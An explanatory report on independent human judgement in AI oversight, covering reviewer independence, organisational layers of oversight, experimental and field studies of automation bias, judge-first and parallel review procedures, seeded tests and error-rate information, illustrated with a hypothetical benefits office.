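# Independent human judgement in AI oversight: information, organisational structure and periodic audits

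## What does it mean for a human overseer to judge independently?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the harm it may do. Hospitals use AI systems to read scans, employers use them to rank applicants, and laws and company policies often require a person to oversee them. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. The aim is for a person to notice and correct the system's errors, but the person assigned may be unable to do either. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where an organisation can point to a reviewer, but the reviewer lacks the time, evidence, authority or incentives to exercise independent judgement. The paper is a perspective piece and does not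 estimate how common this is.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) insist in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an organisation has to designate people for oversight, train them and give them a place in its structure. An overseer is anyone with such an assignment, whether for single cases, for a whole system or for compliance with the rules, so a bystander who happens to spot a fault is not an overseer. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues note in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that overseers may be employees who use the system in their own work or people from outside the organisation. A reviewer is an overseer who examines individual outputs or decisions. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the system's output, and the override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers override.

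The system usually involves two organisations, a provider that develops and supplies it and a deployer that uses it in its own work. Both terms come from the AI Act. The legal definition of a provider, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, is a little wider and includes an organisation that has someone else develop the system but markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A hospital that builds a tool for its own wards and runs it under its own name is therefore both provider and deployer.

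Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the bias is most likely with a system that works well, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing goes wrong for a while, this habit can become carelessness, and reviewers do miss errors.

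An overseer judges independently when they assess the evidence themselves and are free to act on their conclusion, even if it contradicts the system or inconveniences the employer. They may still agree with the system. A reviewer may approve every output because they studied each one and found it sound, or without studying any of them, and Kasneci and Kasneci warn against confusing the two.

### Independent of what?

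An overseer may need independence from the system's output, from the people who built or bought the system, and from the employer's interest in speed or cost. In practice, an overseer can have one kind of independence without the others, and each kind fails differently.

Independence from the output concerns how a person arrives at a view. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives it a mathematical form. The paper deals with software security, but the reasoning fits any pairing of a system with a checker. Let b(x) be the probability that the system makes an error on case x, and t(x) the probability that the checker misses that error if it is there. If nothing further links the two within a single case, the probability that an error occurs and slips through is

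E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E means the average over all cases and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two probabilities rise and fall together. People who count on a second pair of eyes tend to think only of the product. Suppose, though, that half of all cases are easy and half are hard. On the easy ones the system never errs and the checker would miss nothing. On the hard ones the system errs 20% of the time and the checker misses 40% of the errors. The averages are 10% and 20%, and their product suggests that 2% of cases go wrong unnoticed. The true figure is 4%, because every error falls where the checker is weakest.

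A reviewer and an AI system can share blind spots without any contact between them. A reviewer who reads the system's verdict before forming a view is also, on Ghanem's analysis, no longer independent of it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant. The score acts as an anchor, drawing the judge's attention to whatever in the file agrees with it and making a verdict of high risk more likely. Because independence depends on both the reviewer and the system, the same reviewer may be a good check on one system and a poor check on another.

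Independence from the people who built or bought the system is about whom the overseer answers to. An engineer who spent two years on a tool, or a manager who persuaded the board to pay for it, has reasons to think well of it. If that manager also decides which records the overseer sees and what happens to complaints, even an independent judgement of a case may have no effect.

The employer's interest in speed or cost can influence an overseer even where nobody has any attachment to the system. A reviewer who disagrees with the system has to open the file, write reasons and perhaps defend them, which usually takes longer than agreeing.

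Software engineers faced a closely related problem long before current AI systems. A 1993 US National Academies report on Space Shuttle software described a checking team's independence as its freedom to operate without interference or restraint. The report also observed that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut back checks, even though large changes made against a critical deadline call for more of them. NASA's *IV&V Overview* follows the engineering body IEEE in dividing independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. Technical independence means that the checkers apply their own expertise to the product, managerial independence concerns who directs them, and financial independence concerns who controls the money.

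A trial in Medicare, the US federal health insurance mainly for older people, shows how a person could have one kind of independence and lack the others. The trial, called WISeR, uses AI in prior authorisation, an insurer's check before it agrees to pay for a treatment. According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, a private technology company administers the reviews in each of six states. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, promises that appropriately licensed clinicians will determine every recommendation against payment. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) reports that the companies themselves must have the clinicians who validate the determinations.

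A clinician at one of these companies might read the patient's record and decide whether the knee operation is justified before looking at the system's recommendation. Her view would then be independent of the system's output, but her employer runs the system, so complaints about it go to people with a stake in it. Her employer also has a financial interest in her decision. According to CMS slides, the companies earn a share of averted expenditures and receive no fixed or per-claim fee, so they earn nothing from an approval. Under CMS payment rules, a company also receives no payment for a denial that is overturned on appeal, and may have to give money back, but this protects patients only if someone appeals. The payment formula is not evidence that the company's clinicians judge badly. How much the company's financial interest affects them depends on its targets and how it rates its staff.

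Conversely, an outside specialist on a fixed salary, with no tie to the toolmaker, would still lack independence from the system's output if every file began with the system's verdict.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Requiring independence rules out certain influences on the overseer, but it doesn't establish what the overseer needs to be effective. Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this they derive four conditions a person must meet to avert a risk reliably.

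Causal power is the overseer's ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. For a factory robot, this may mean a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider. Pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default, do not give the overseer this power.

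Epistemic access means knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. This knowledge can be imperfect as long as it is sufficient for the purpose.

Self-control means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion removes this ability, and the job itself can too. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person cannot help losing attention.

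An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to do the job for its proper purpose. An overseer who wants to keep out applicants of a certain race could have full power, knowledge and self-control, and use them all to do harm. More ordinary problems, such as indifference or a competing duty, also count as failures of intention.

An overseer is effective only if all four conditions hold, though each is a matter of degree and how much of each is needed depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues add that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the result. An organisation that withholds the case records or the authority to override therefore also weakens its own grounds for holding the reviewer responsible.

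The paper lists sixteen factors that help or hinder the four conditions and sorts them into technical design, the individual and the environment. Its list supports the division below of who must supply each condition, though the paper does not address that question directly. "Organisation" here includes the provider where the provider supplies the controls or technical information.

| Condition | What an individual can bring | What only an organisation can supply |
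|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Skill in using the controls | Authority to override, controls that work, a process in which an override counts |
| Epistemic access | Subject expertise, the effort to look | Case records, information about the system, time to study both |
| Self-control | Discipline, arriving fit for work | Hours, workload and tasks on which a normal person can stay attentive |
| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce harm | A role without conflicting duties or rewards |

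Causal power depends most clearly on the organisation, because reviewers cannot grant themselves authority. Fitting intentions depend most on the individual, but an employer can undermine them. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the system that scores them. If the only way to remedy unfairness is to invite people with lower scores, the two duties conflict, and good character does not determine which takes priority.

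They also place "independent thinking" under the environment rather than personal traits, because of the anchoring effect. Whether people can think for themselves about a case depends partly on when the workflow shows them the machine's answer, so recruiting strong-minded reviewers will not be enough. The scheme is a conceptual analysis, and they say that some of the links between factors and conditions still need considerable empirical research.

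### Three layers of oversight

The judge, the clinician and the personnel manager all look at cases one at a time, so they can't see many of the faults. Gaube and colleagues separate the task, which an AI system performs with or without human users, from the oversight of that task, and argue that oversight often needs at least three layers.

The main example is a tool that examines head CT scans for acute bleeding. It highlights suspect regions and gives a score for the probability of a haemorrhage. A missed bleed may delay treatment, and a false alarm may lead to a needless intervention.

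Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they do harm. Here, the radiologist who reports on the scan is responsible for it. They compare the tool's output with the image, the patient's history and any earlier scans, and can override the output, correct the report or ask for a second opinion.

Systemic oversight means reviewing many cases together and changing the system or how people use it. For example, senior radiologists and clinical safety staff study an AI radiology tool's error patterns weekly or monthly, and after incidents. They might find that the tool does worse for one group of patients, or that its performance changed after a software update. They can restrict the tool to certain patients, suspend it or have it retrained.

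Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. Compliance officers, accreditation bodies and regulators can order retraining, restrict the tool's use or withdraw its certification. Gaube and colleagues' general definition describes this layer as monitoring in real time, but in the head-scan example it works largely from incident reports and periodic audits. An audit is a structured examination of a system and its oversight against stated criteria, by people who did not build or run it.

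The layers consist of roles, and one person can fill several. The radiologist who uses the tool to read a scan also oversees it in real time. If she reports that the tool keeps mistaking calcium deposits for blood, she also informs the systemic layer. The layers depend on these reports because a radiologist cannot retrain the model and a safety officer does not see each patient.

Each layer can lose its independence in a different way. The radiologist works under time pressure with the tool's marks already on the image. Senior staff are further removed from individual cases, but Gaube and colleagues list dependence on the vendor among the constraints on these staff. A regulator is outside the hospital and its budget, and so learns of problems late and secondhand. A hospital that strengthens only the radiologist's position does not address the weaknesses in the other two layers.

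The framework grew out of a week-long seminar in Germany in 2025, and its developers tried it in paper exercises on hiring, air traffic control and insulin delivery as well as radiology. In the hiring case, writing down who did what exposed a risk that neither of two overseers would be clearly responsible. The exercises suggest that the framework helps people find gaps in a design, but they don't show whether oversight designed this way catches more errors.

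### The benefits office

A hypothetical public benefits office receives 10,000 claims a week, of which 100 are invalid, meaning that the claimant has no right to the payment. An AI system screens the claims and flags 200 a week as probably invalid, 80 of them rightly and 120 wrongly. Four reviewers each have 30 hours a week to examine the flagged claims. A reviewer who finds a flagged claim valid and approves it has overridden the system. The office is the deployer, the company that supplied the system is the provider, and the four reviewers are the real-time layer of oversight.

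## Do reviewers catch a system's mistakes, and which review procedures help?

The AI system at the benefits office flags 200 claims each week, and the four reviewers have to find the 120 that are valid. Researchers studying similar work in experiments and in real offices have found that people correct some of a system's mistakes, adopt others, and seldom notice when the system gets worse. People seem to do best when they have evidence of their own to compare with the system's output.

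### Hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran a large experiment on whether human oversight stops an AI system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. To simulate doing a job, each applicant did as many sums as possible in five minutes. To simulate repaying a bank, each received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to send back.

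The researchers then trained models to predict how applicants would perform. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. Both generic models, one for hiring and one for lending, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair AI's grades and 477 saw the generic AI's. The researchers told the generic AI group that relying on that AI might lead them to discriminate.

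The professionals who decided alone favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the bias against men disappeared, but the bias against Italians did not. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians, so the warning did not prevent this.

This happened even though the professionals gave fairly little attention to the AI. When two applicants' overall grades differed by two points, they picked the better-graded one only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, and most would have earned more by always following either. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Across the generic group's 5,724 choices, however, a slight influence in one direction was enough to change which sex was at a disadvantage,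 an effect nobody could have seen by looking at a single pair.

The professionals' own preferences for certain kinds of applicant, which each had stated beforehand, also affected their choices. The effect was about the same with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI.

Thirteen of the participants later took part in interviews and workshops. They could tell their own biases from their organisation's, but they saw their job as representing their employer, and they put the company's interest above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that without feedback they could not judge how their decisions had turned out. The full study report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases.

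Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common this attitude is. The experiment did not involve an employer, so it did not measure how far people defer to one. The professionals saw only six facts about each applicant and could not ask for more. The AI's grades were based on the same six facts, so the professionals had little information for checking a grade they suspected was wrong. The researchers also did not test the models on a separate set of applicants, so the models may have been less accurate than the reported 85% to 92%.

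At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, an AI system recommends 100 candidates for each vacancy from a database of over 180,000 CVs. Recruiters can go through the list and then search the database for more people, or skip the list and only search. The search results hide names, photographs and gender. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex.

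They measured gender balance by dividing the share of all women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a lower ratio means that women are underrepresented. For the AI alone, they calculated what the ratio would have been if Jobindex had simply contacted its top recommendations.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's to men's contact rate |
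|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| The AI alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.854 |
| Of these, candidates from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Of these, candidates from the later search | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produce the fairest lists. However, the gap between the combined method and recruiters alone is only 0.041, and recruiters chose when to use the AI's list, often based on the job's sector and apparent difficulty. The ratio compares contacted women with all women in the database, whatever their trade, so a batch of vacancies with more plumbing jobs would score lower no matter who chose the candidates. The AI's own top recommendations scored 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters used the list and 0.699 across all vacancies, which suggests that the jobs differed slightly.

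A comparison within the same vacancies is more reliable. Where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.710 for the AI's top recommendations and 0.791 for the people recruiters picked from the list. So the recruiters corrected part of the AI's imbalance, while the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment took on the generic AI's bias. The studies differ in too many ways to say why, but the Danish recruiters could not see an applicant's gender, and they could read whole CVs and look for other people. The balance also improved as they looked more closely, with the ratio rising from 0.734 for the candidates they saw in the results to 0.783 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.854 for those they contacted.

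Neither study shows whether people chose the best candidates. Jobindex does not learn who gets the job.

### When call workers did catch errors

Errors in an American child welfare tool give more direct evidence about whether reviewers catch mistakes. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decided whether to investigate a report of child abuse or neglect. If the tool scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it added a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen incorrect scores.

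De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and looked at what the workers had done. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those where the score was too low and about 30% of the rest. The results suggest that they were right to do so, because the agency went on to offer services in more than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory flag, but 57% of those flagged by mistake.

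The workers may never have realised that the tool was faulty. They still had the call and the family's records, which the fault had not affected, and many had learnt to assess reports before the tool existed. A worker who judged the family from this material would often reach the right decision whatever the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this information and experience helped, but they could not vary either to test this.

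The same researchers were more cautious in a second paper on the data (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). The fault did not affect cases at random, so those with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways that would have affected workers' decisions whatever the score. Also, only 41 cases had a mistaken mandatory flag. Workers investigated these more often than similar cases without a flag, which hints at automation bias, but the numbers are too small to be sure. There is therefore good evidence that workers caught scores that were too low, but only weak evidence that they caught false alarms. Reviewers at the benefits office see only flagged claims, so false alarms are the only system errors they can catch. They never see the 20 invalid claims that the system fails to flag each week.

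The second paper also found that the workers reduced racial disparities compared with the tool alone. They investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports. If the county had investigated the same number of reports but chosen those with the highest scores, the figures would have been 66% and 51%. The workers reduced the gap by taking other information into account, not by treating the scores differently according to race.

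New staff may be worse at catching a system's mistakes. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers stayed closer to the tool's scores than senior workers who had made decisions before it was introduced. If people are able to disagree with the tool because they have worked without it, an office will lose that ability as its senior staff leave.

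People with plenty of evidence of their own can also ignore a tool almost completely. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county had randomly assigned some of the teams to see a new tool's risk score. Teams took notice of very high and very low scores, but they tended to discount a score that differed from their own view, arguing that the tool relied too much on old records and lacked context. The researchers found only two occasions when a high score changed a team's decision. Teams that respond this way will adopt few of the tool's mistakes, but they will also rarely use it to correct their own.

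### Judging before seeing the output

A wrong suggestion can greatly reduce a reviewer's accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

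One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's. Psychologists call this a form of cognitive forcing, because it makes people think a case through. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which clinicians were noticeably more likely to defer to an AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Deference was particularly strong when physicians first read a language model's explanation. An experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in 2021 also found that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance. But in 2022 Fogliato and colleagues described research results on asking for the user's decision first as mixed.

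*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues in November 2026, reports a trial of the procedure with an AI that got steadily worse. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier checks, but set it to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

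In the first block, the physicians classified 81.45% of the recordings correctly, which was worse than the AI alone. In the second and third blocks, they did better than the AI, which was right 60% and 50% of the time. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, but the physicians still got 58.33% right, so they had evidently rejected a good deal of bad advice. From the second block onwards, however, they were less accurate than physicians in the judge-first group were before seeing the advice. The accuracy of that group's first answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks.

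Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18 (37.5%). This fits the finding in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

Judging first made no overall difference to accuracy, and in the last block the judge-first group got 52.08% right, compared with 64.58% in the group that saw the AI's answer first. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, its answer differed from every correct first judgement and matched every incorrect one. Switching to the AI's answer could therefore only turn a right answer into a wrong one. The procedure prevented the AI from influencing the physicians' first judgements, but it did nothing to stop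 them from switching afterwards.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the judge-first group, confidence in the first answer had dropped by the third block, although the answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI did not drop clearly until the fourth block. The physicians had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, so they may have taken each disagreement as a sign of their own error.

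This is one small trial. In its last block, the researchers also mismatched the sound and picture of each recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, so they cannot separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the AI's errors. The physicians also had no patient in front of them and could not order further tests. The result does not overturn the evidence that people defer more when they see the AI's answer first, but it shows that an organisation cannot rely on having reviewers judge a case before they see that answer to protect it from a failing system, at least when they have nothing else to check a disagreement against.

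An organisation that keeps the first answers can also compare them with the system's, a use of the procedure that the trial did not examine. Suppose that physicians are right 80% of the time on their own and that their mistakes are independent of the AI's. While the AI is right 90% of the time, the two will agree on 74% of recordings (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If the AI becomes wrong every time, agreement will fall to 20%. A physician who sees only ten recordings may dismiss the drop as chance, but a safety officer with the records of 48 physicians would almost certainly notice it.

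### A second reviewer

Organisations that do not trust a single reviewer often add a second. The second reviewer may see the first one's decision (sequential review), or the two may read the file separately without knowing each other's decisions, with a third person settling any disagreement (parallel review). Several European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram.

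Reviewers stay more independent when they work in parallel than in sequence, because in sequence the first decision anchors the second reviewer, just as an AI's output would. The first reviewer may also take less care, knowing that someone else will check.

Under Allegheny County's form of review in sequence, a worker could accept a mandatory flag alone but needed a supervisor's agreement to reject it. This made disagreeing with the tool harder than agreeing. Fogliato and colleagues saw signs of automation bias on mistaken flags, though their data cannot show that the rule was the cause. Still, an organisation that wants its reviewers to feel free to disagree should also ask for a second opinion on some agreements.

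In the benefits office, the arrangement of reviewers could make a large difference. Suppose each reviewer, working alone, would wrongly uphold the flag on 30% of the 120 valid claims each week, or 36. If a second reviewer then checks every rejection and, influenced by the first decision, lets 70% of the mistaken ones stand, about 25 people with valid claims still lose their payments. If the two work in parallel and their errors are unrelated, both will wrongly uphold the flag on only 9% of the valid claims, or about 11. When only one of them makes a mistake, they will disagree, and the third person can correct it.

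In practice the errors will be related, because reviewers tend to find the same claims hard. If reviewers wrongly uphold 10% of flags on easy claims and 50% on hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common, the average is still 30%. But both reviewers will now wrongly uphold the flags on about 16 valid claims rather than 11. Their errors will overlap further if both have read the AI's reasons for flagging the claim. At least one of them should decide without seeing the AI's output, and it helps if the two have different backgrounds.

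Parallel review takes a lot of time. The four reviewers have 120 hours a week for 200 claims, or 36 minutes per claim. Reading every claim twice would leave 18 minutes per reading, and less once reviewers spent time settling disagreements. If rushing raised each reviewer's error rate from 30% to 55%, two reviewers would do no better than one did before, even if their errors were unrelated. The office could instead have a second person read a random 40 claims a week, which would leave 30 minutes per reading. This would not directly protect most claimants, but it would show the office how often its reviewers disagree and on what kinds of claim.

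### Seeded tests

Airport security staff look at X-ray images of luggage for hours and almost never see a bomb. To keep them alert, many airports use Threat Image Projection, software that inserts an image of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener marks the bag as suspicious or lets it through, the software shows whether they caught or missed the artificial threat and records the result. This is a seeded test, which places a case with a known error among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it.

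People searching for an object tend to miss it more often when it is rare. The projected images should counteract this by regularly giving screeners artificial threats to find. They also provide feedback, which screeners hardly ever get from ordinary luggage and which the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study said they lacked.

The record shows how well a screener detects the stored images. A good score is only indirect evidence that the screener would spot a real bomb, because the images may not closely resemble what an attacker would pack, and too few real bombs turn up at airports to check.

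The method would suit AI systems that rarely make mistakes. Suppose a system makes one mistake in 500 outputs and a reviewer examines 50 a week. The reviewer will come across a mistake about once every ten weeks, and may well have stopped looking by then. With two seeded cases a week, there would nearly always be something to find.

Wrong flags make up 60% of the reviewers' work at the benefits office, so seeded tests would be useful there for a different reason. When a reviewer rejects a real claim, the office often can't find out whether the claimant was entitled to the money. With an invented claim, the office knows the answer and can tell the reviewer the same day. An auditor could also use the results.

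The invented claims would have to look real, and their wrong flags would have to resemble the system's actual mistakes. Otherwise, reviewers could learn to recognise the tests and pass them without getting better at the job. The office would also have to remove each test before it led to a payment or an investigation.

Seeded tests check the reviewer, so they would not have revealed to the heart-sound physicians that their AI was failing. People can detect such a failure only by running the system on cases with known answers, or by comparing its output with judgements that people made without it.

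### From the laboratory to the office

In a laboratory, researchers know the right answers, decide when the AI will be wrong and can change one part of the procedure at a time. Schlicker and colleagues could make an AI fail completely, which a hospital could not do with real patients. The researchers in Allegheny County studied errors that happened by accident, so they can't say whether the records, the workers' experience or something else allowed the workers to catch them.

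Experimenters gain this control by leaving out most of the organisation. The radiologists in the mammogram study saw 12 wrong suggestions among the last 40. People who use a real tool may see far fewer and grow less watchful, or may learn its weak points over several years. The heart-sound physicians had no colleague to ask and no patients waiting. The hiring and banking professionals were paid for picking applicants who performed well and had no manager to object if they overrode the AI, though their interviews suggest that a manager's wishes would have mattered to them. Experiments like these can reveal a weakness that most people share, such as giving up a correct answer when a trusted system gives a different one. They cannot show whether a particular employer makes it worse through targets or blame, or whether anyone acts when a reviewer reports a fault.

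An organisation can learn more by experimenting on its own procedures, as Douglas County did when it randomly chose which teams saw the score. The benefits office could have its reviewers judge a random half of the flagged claims before seeing the AI's output. Each week, a senior colleague who sees neither the AI's output nor the reviewer's decision could reassess 20 claims from each half. After 12 weeks, the 240 claims from each half would give the office a good chance of detecting a fall in mistakes from 30% to 20%, though not a much smaller one. The result would apply only to that office, but it would reflect the office's own files, deadlines and managers.

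## What information does an overseer need, and who must supply it?

The physicians in the heart-sound trial had little besides their AI's past accuracy to judge it by, while the call workers in Allegheny County could consult the family's records. An overseer may need six kinds of information: the system's purpose and limits, its error rates, the inputs it used in a case, evidence that did not pass through it, its uncertainty, and whether past decisions turned out to be right. The provider must supply some of this information and the deployer must supply some, and some of it exists only if someone pays to collect it.

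### Purpose and limits

A reviewer who knows what a system is for can recognise a case it was not designed for. Suppose the benefits office's provider developed its system on claims from people with monthly wages. A flag on a market trader's claim would then deserve less weight, but only a reviewer who knew how the system was developed would think to discount it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's guide *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends training reviewers on a system's capabilities and limits and showing them examples of its past mistakes. Research suggests that seeing failures during training can reduce automation bias. Reviewers may also need to know which kind of mistake does more harm. At the benefits office, the two kinds are paying an invalid claim and refusing a valid one. The guide describes a tool in the Basque Country that predicts severe violence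 between partners. Police officers and judges there reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores and sometimes followed them uncritically.

People who try overseeing a system soon ask for this kind of information. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists check an AI's marking of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found it ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about using knowledge of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to find undeserved points, or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops recorded what people wanted but did not test whether it would help them catch more errors.

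All three layers of oversight need to know the AI system's purpose and limits. Reviewers use this information to decide when to doubt an output. Safety officers use it to judge whether current cases still resemble those the provider tested, and compliance officers use it to check that the organisation uses the system only as intended.

### Error rates

Each week the benefits office's claims divide as follows.

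| | Invalid claims | Valid claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The system is right about the 80 invalid claims that it flags and the 9,780 valid claims that it leaves alone:

(80 + 9,780) / 10,000 = 98.6%

But a reviewer sees only the flagged claims, and there the system is mostly wrong:

120 / 200 = 60%

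Both figures are correct. The system wrongly flags only 1.2% of valid claims, but valid claims are so common that these mistakes outnumber the invalid claims it finds. A system that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate but would find no invalid claims.

A reviewer who is told only the 98.6% figure will probably take it as the chance that a given flag is right. She then starts from odds of about 70 to 1 that the claim is invalid, when the true odds are 80 to 120, or 2 to 3. Suppose she finds a payslip of a kind that is ten times as common among valid claims as among invalid ones. Her odds fall to 7 to 1, so she still rejects the claim. If she had started from the true odds, they would have fallen to 1 to 15, and she would have approved it. She can therefore weigh the evidence correctly and still defer too much to the flag, because nobody gave her the right starting figure.

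The 60% figure could also lead a reviewer to approve every flagged claim without reading it, because most flags are wrong. The office would then pay all 80 invalid claims that the system had found. Reviewers need the figure as a starting point for reading the file.

Overall rates can also hide differences between groups. Suppose that 2,000 of the claimants are self-employed, and that the system flags 100 of their claims, 20 rightly and 80 wrongly. It also flags 100 of the other 8,000 claims, 60 rightly and 40 wrongly. The totals are the same as before, but a valid claim from a self-employed person is about eight times as likely to be flagged as a valid claim from anyone else. Safety officers need the breakdown to have the system changed, and compliance officers need it to check for discrimination.

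The provider cannot supply all these figures. The share of flags that are wrong depends on how common invalid claims are, which differs from office to office. If 500 of the 10,000 claims were invalid and the system's error rates for valid and invalid claims stayed the same, it would correctly flag 400 of them and wrongly flag about 115 valid claims, so only 22% of its flags would be wrong. A provider can report its system's test results, but each deployer has to measure the share of wrong flags on its own cases.

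### Information about the case

A system may flag a claim because it used last year's income or another person's tax record. A reviewer can spot this only if the screen shows the inputs the system used and where they came from. She also needs something to compare them with, such as the original payslip or a phone call to the claimant. If the same system summarises the file, its mistake may appear in both the flag and the summary, and the two will seem to confirm each other.

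Kasneci and Kasneci describe a related problem, "legitimacy laundering", in AI systems that look up documents to support their answers. Citing documents makes a conclusion seem authoritative even if the cited passages do not justify it. They recommend that a system should show the exact passages it relied on, separate evidence from inference, and display conflicting sources instead of silently reconciling them. This would help a reviewer check the system's reasoning, but the reviewer would still need evidence from elsewhere, because the system chooses which passages to show. The deployer has to give reviewers access to the original records and permission to contact people.

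Reviewers can also use information about how sure the system is. Suppose 50 of the 200 flags have a high score and 150 have a low score, and 40 in each group are right. High-scoring flags are then right 80% of the time and low-scoring flags 27% of the time, so reviewers would know where to expect mistakes. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which information about uncertainty led to better decisions than a prediction alone.

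A score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of claims scored 70% turn out to be invalid. One reviewer sees too few cases to check this, so the task belongs to the systemic layer. A score that is calibrated overall may still mislead on unusual cases because, as the EDPS points out, systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own abilities.

### News of past decisions

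Reviewers cannot learn from their decisions unless they find out which ones were right. Gaube and colleagues list feedback on past outcomes among the things that help overseers interpret what they see. In many organisations this feedback is missing or skewed.

Because the benefits office investigates only flagged claims, nobody learns about the 20 invalid ones among the other 9,800. The system flagged every claim the office has recorded as invalid, which could give managers the impression that it catches all invalid claims. If the provider retrains the system on these records, the missed claims will count as valid, and the system will learn to keep missing them. Similarly, lenders never learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid.

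The office could investigate a random sample of unflagged claims, but so few of these are invalid that 100 checks a week would find one about every five weeks. At 36 minutes per claim, the checks would take half of the reviewers' time. The EDPS raises the same problem for organisations that review only a sample of a system's decisions. Errors outside the sample can go unnoticed, especially if the system does badly for one group of people.

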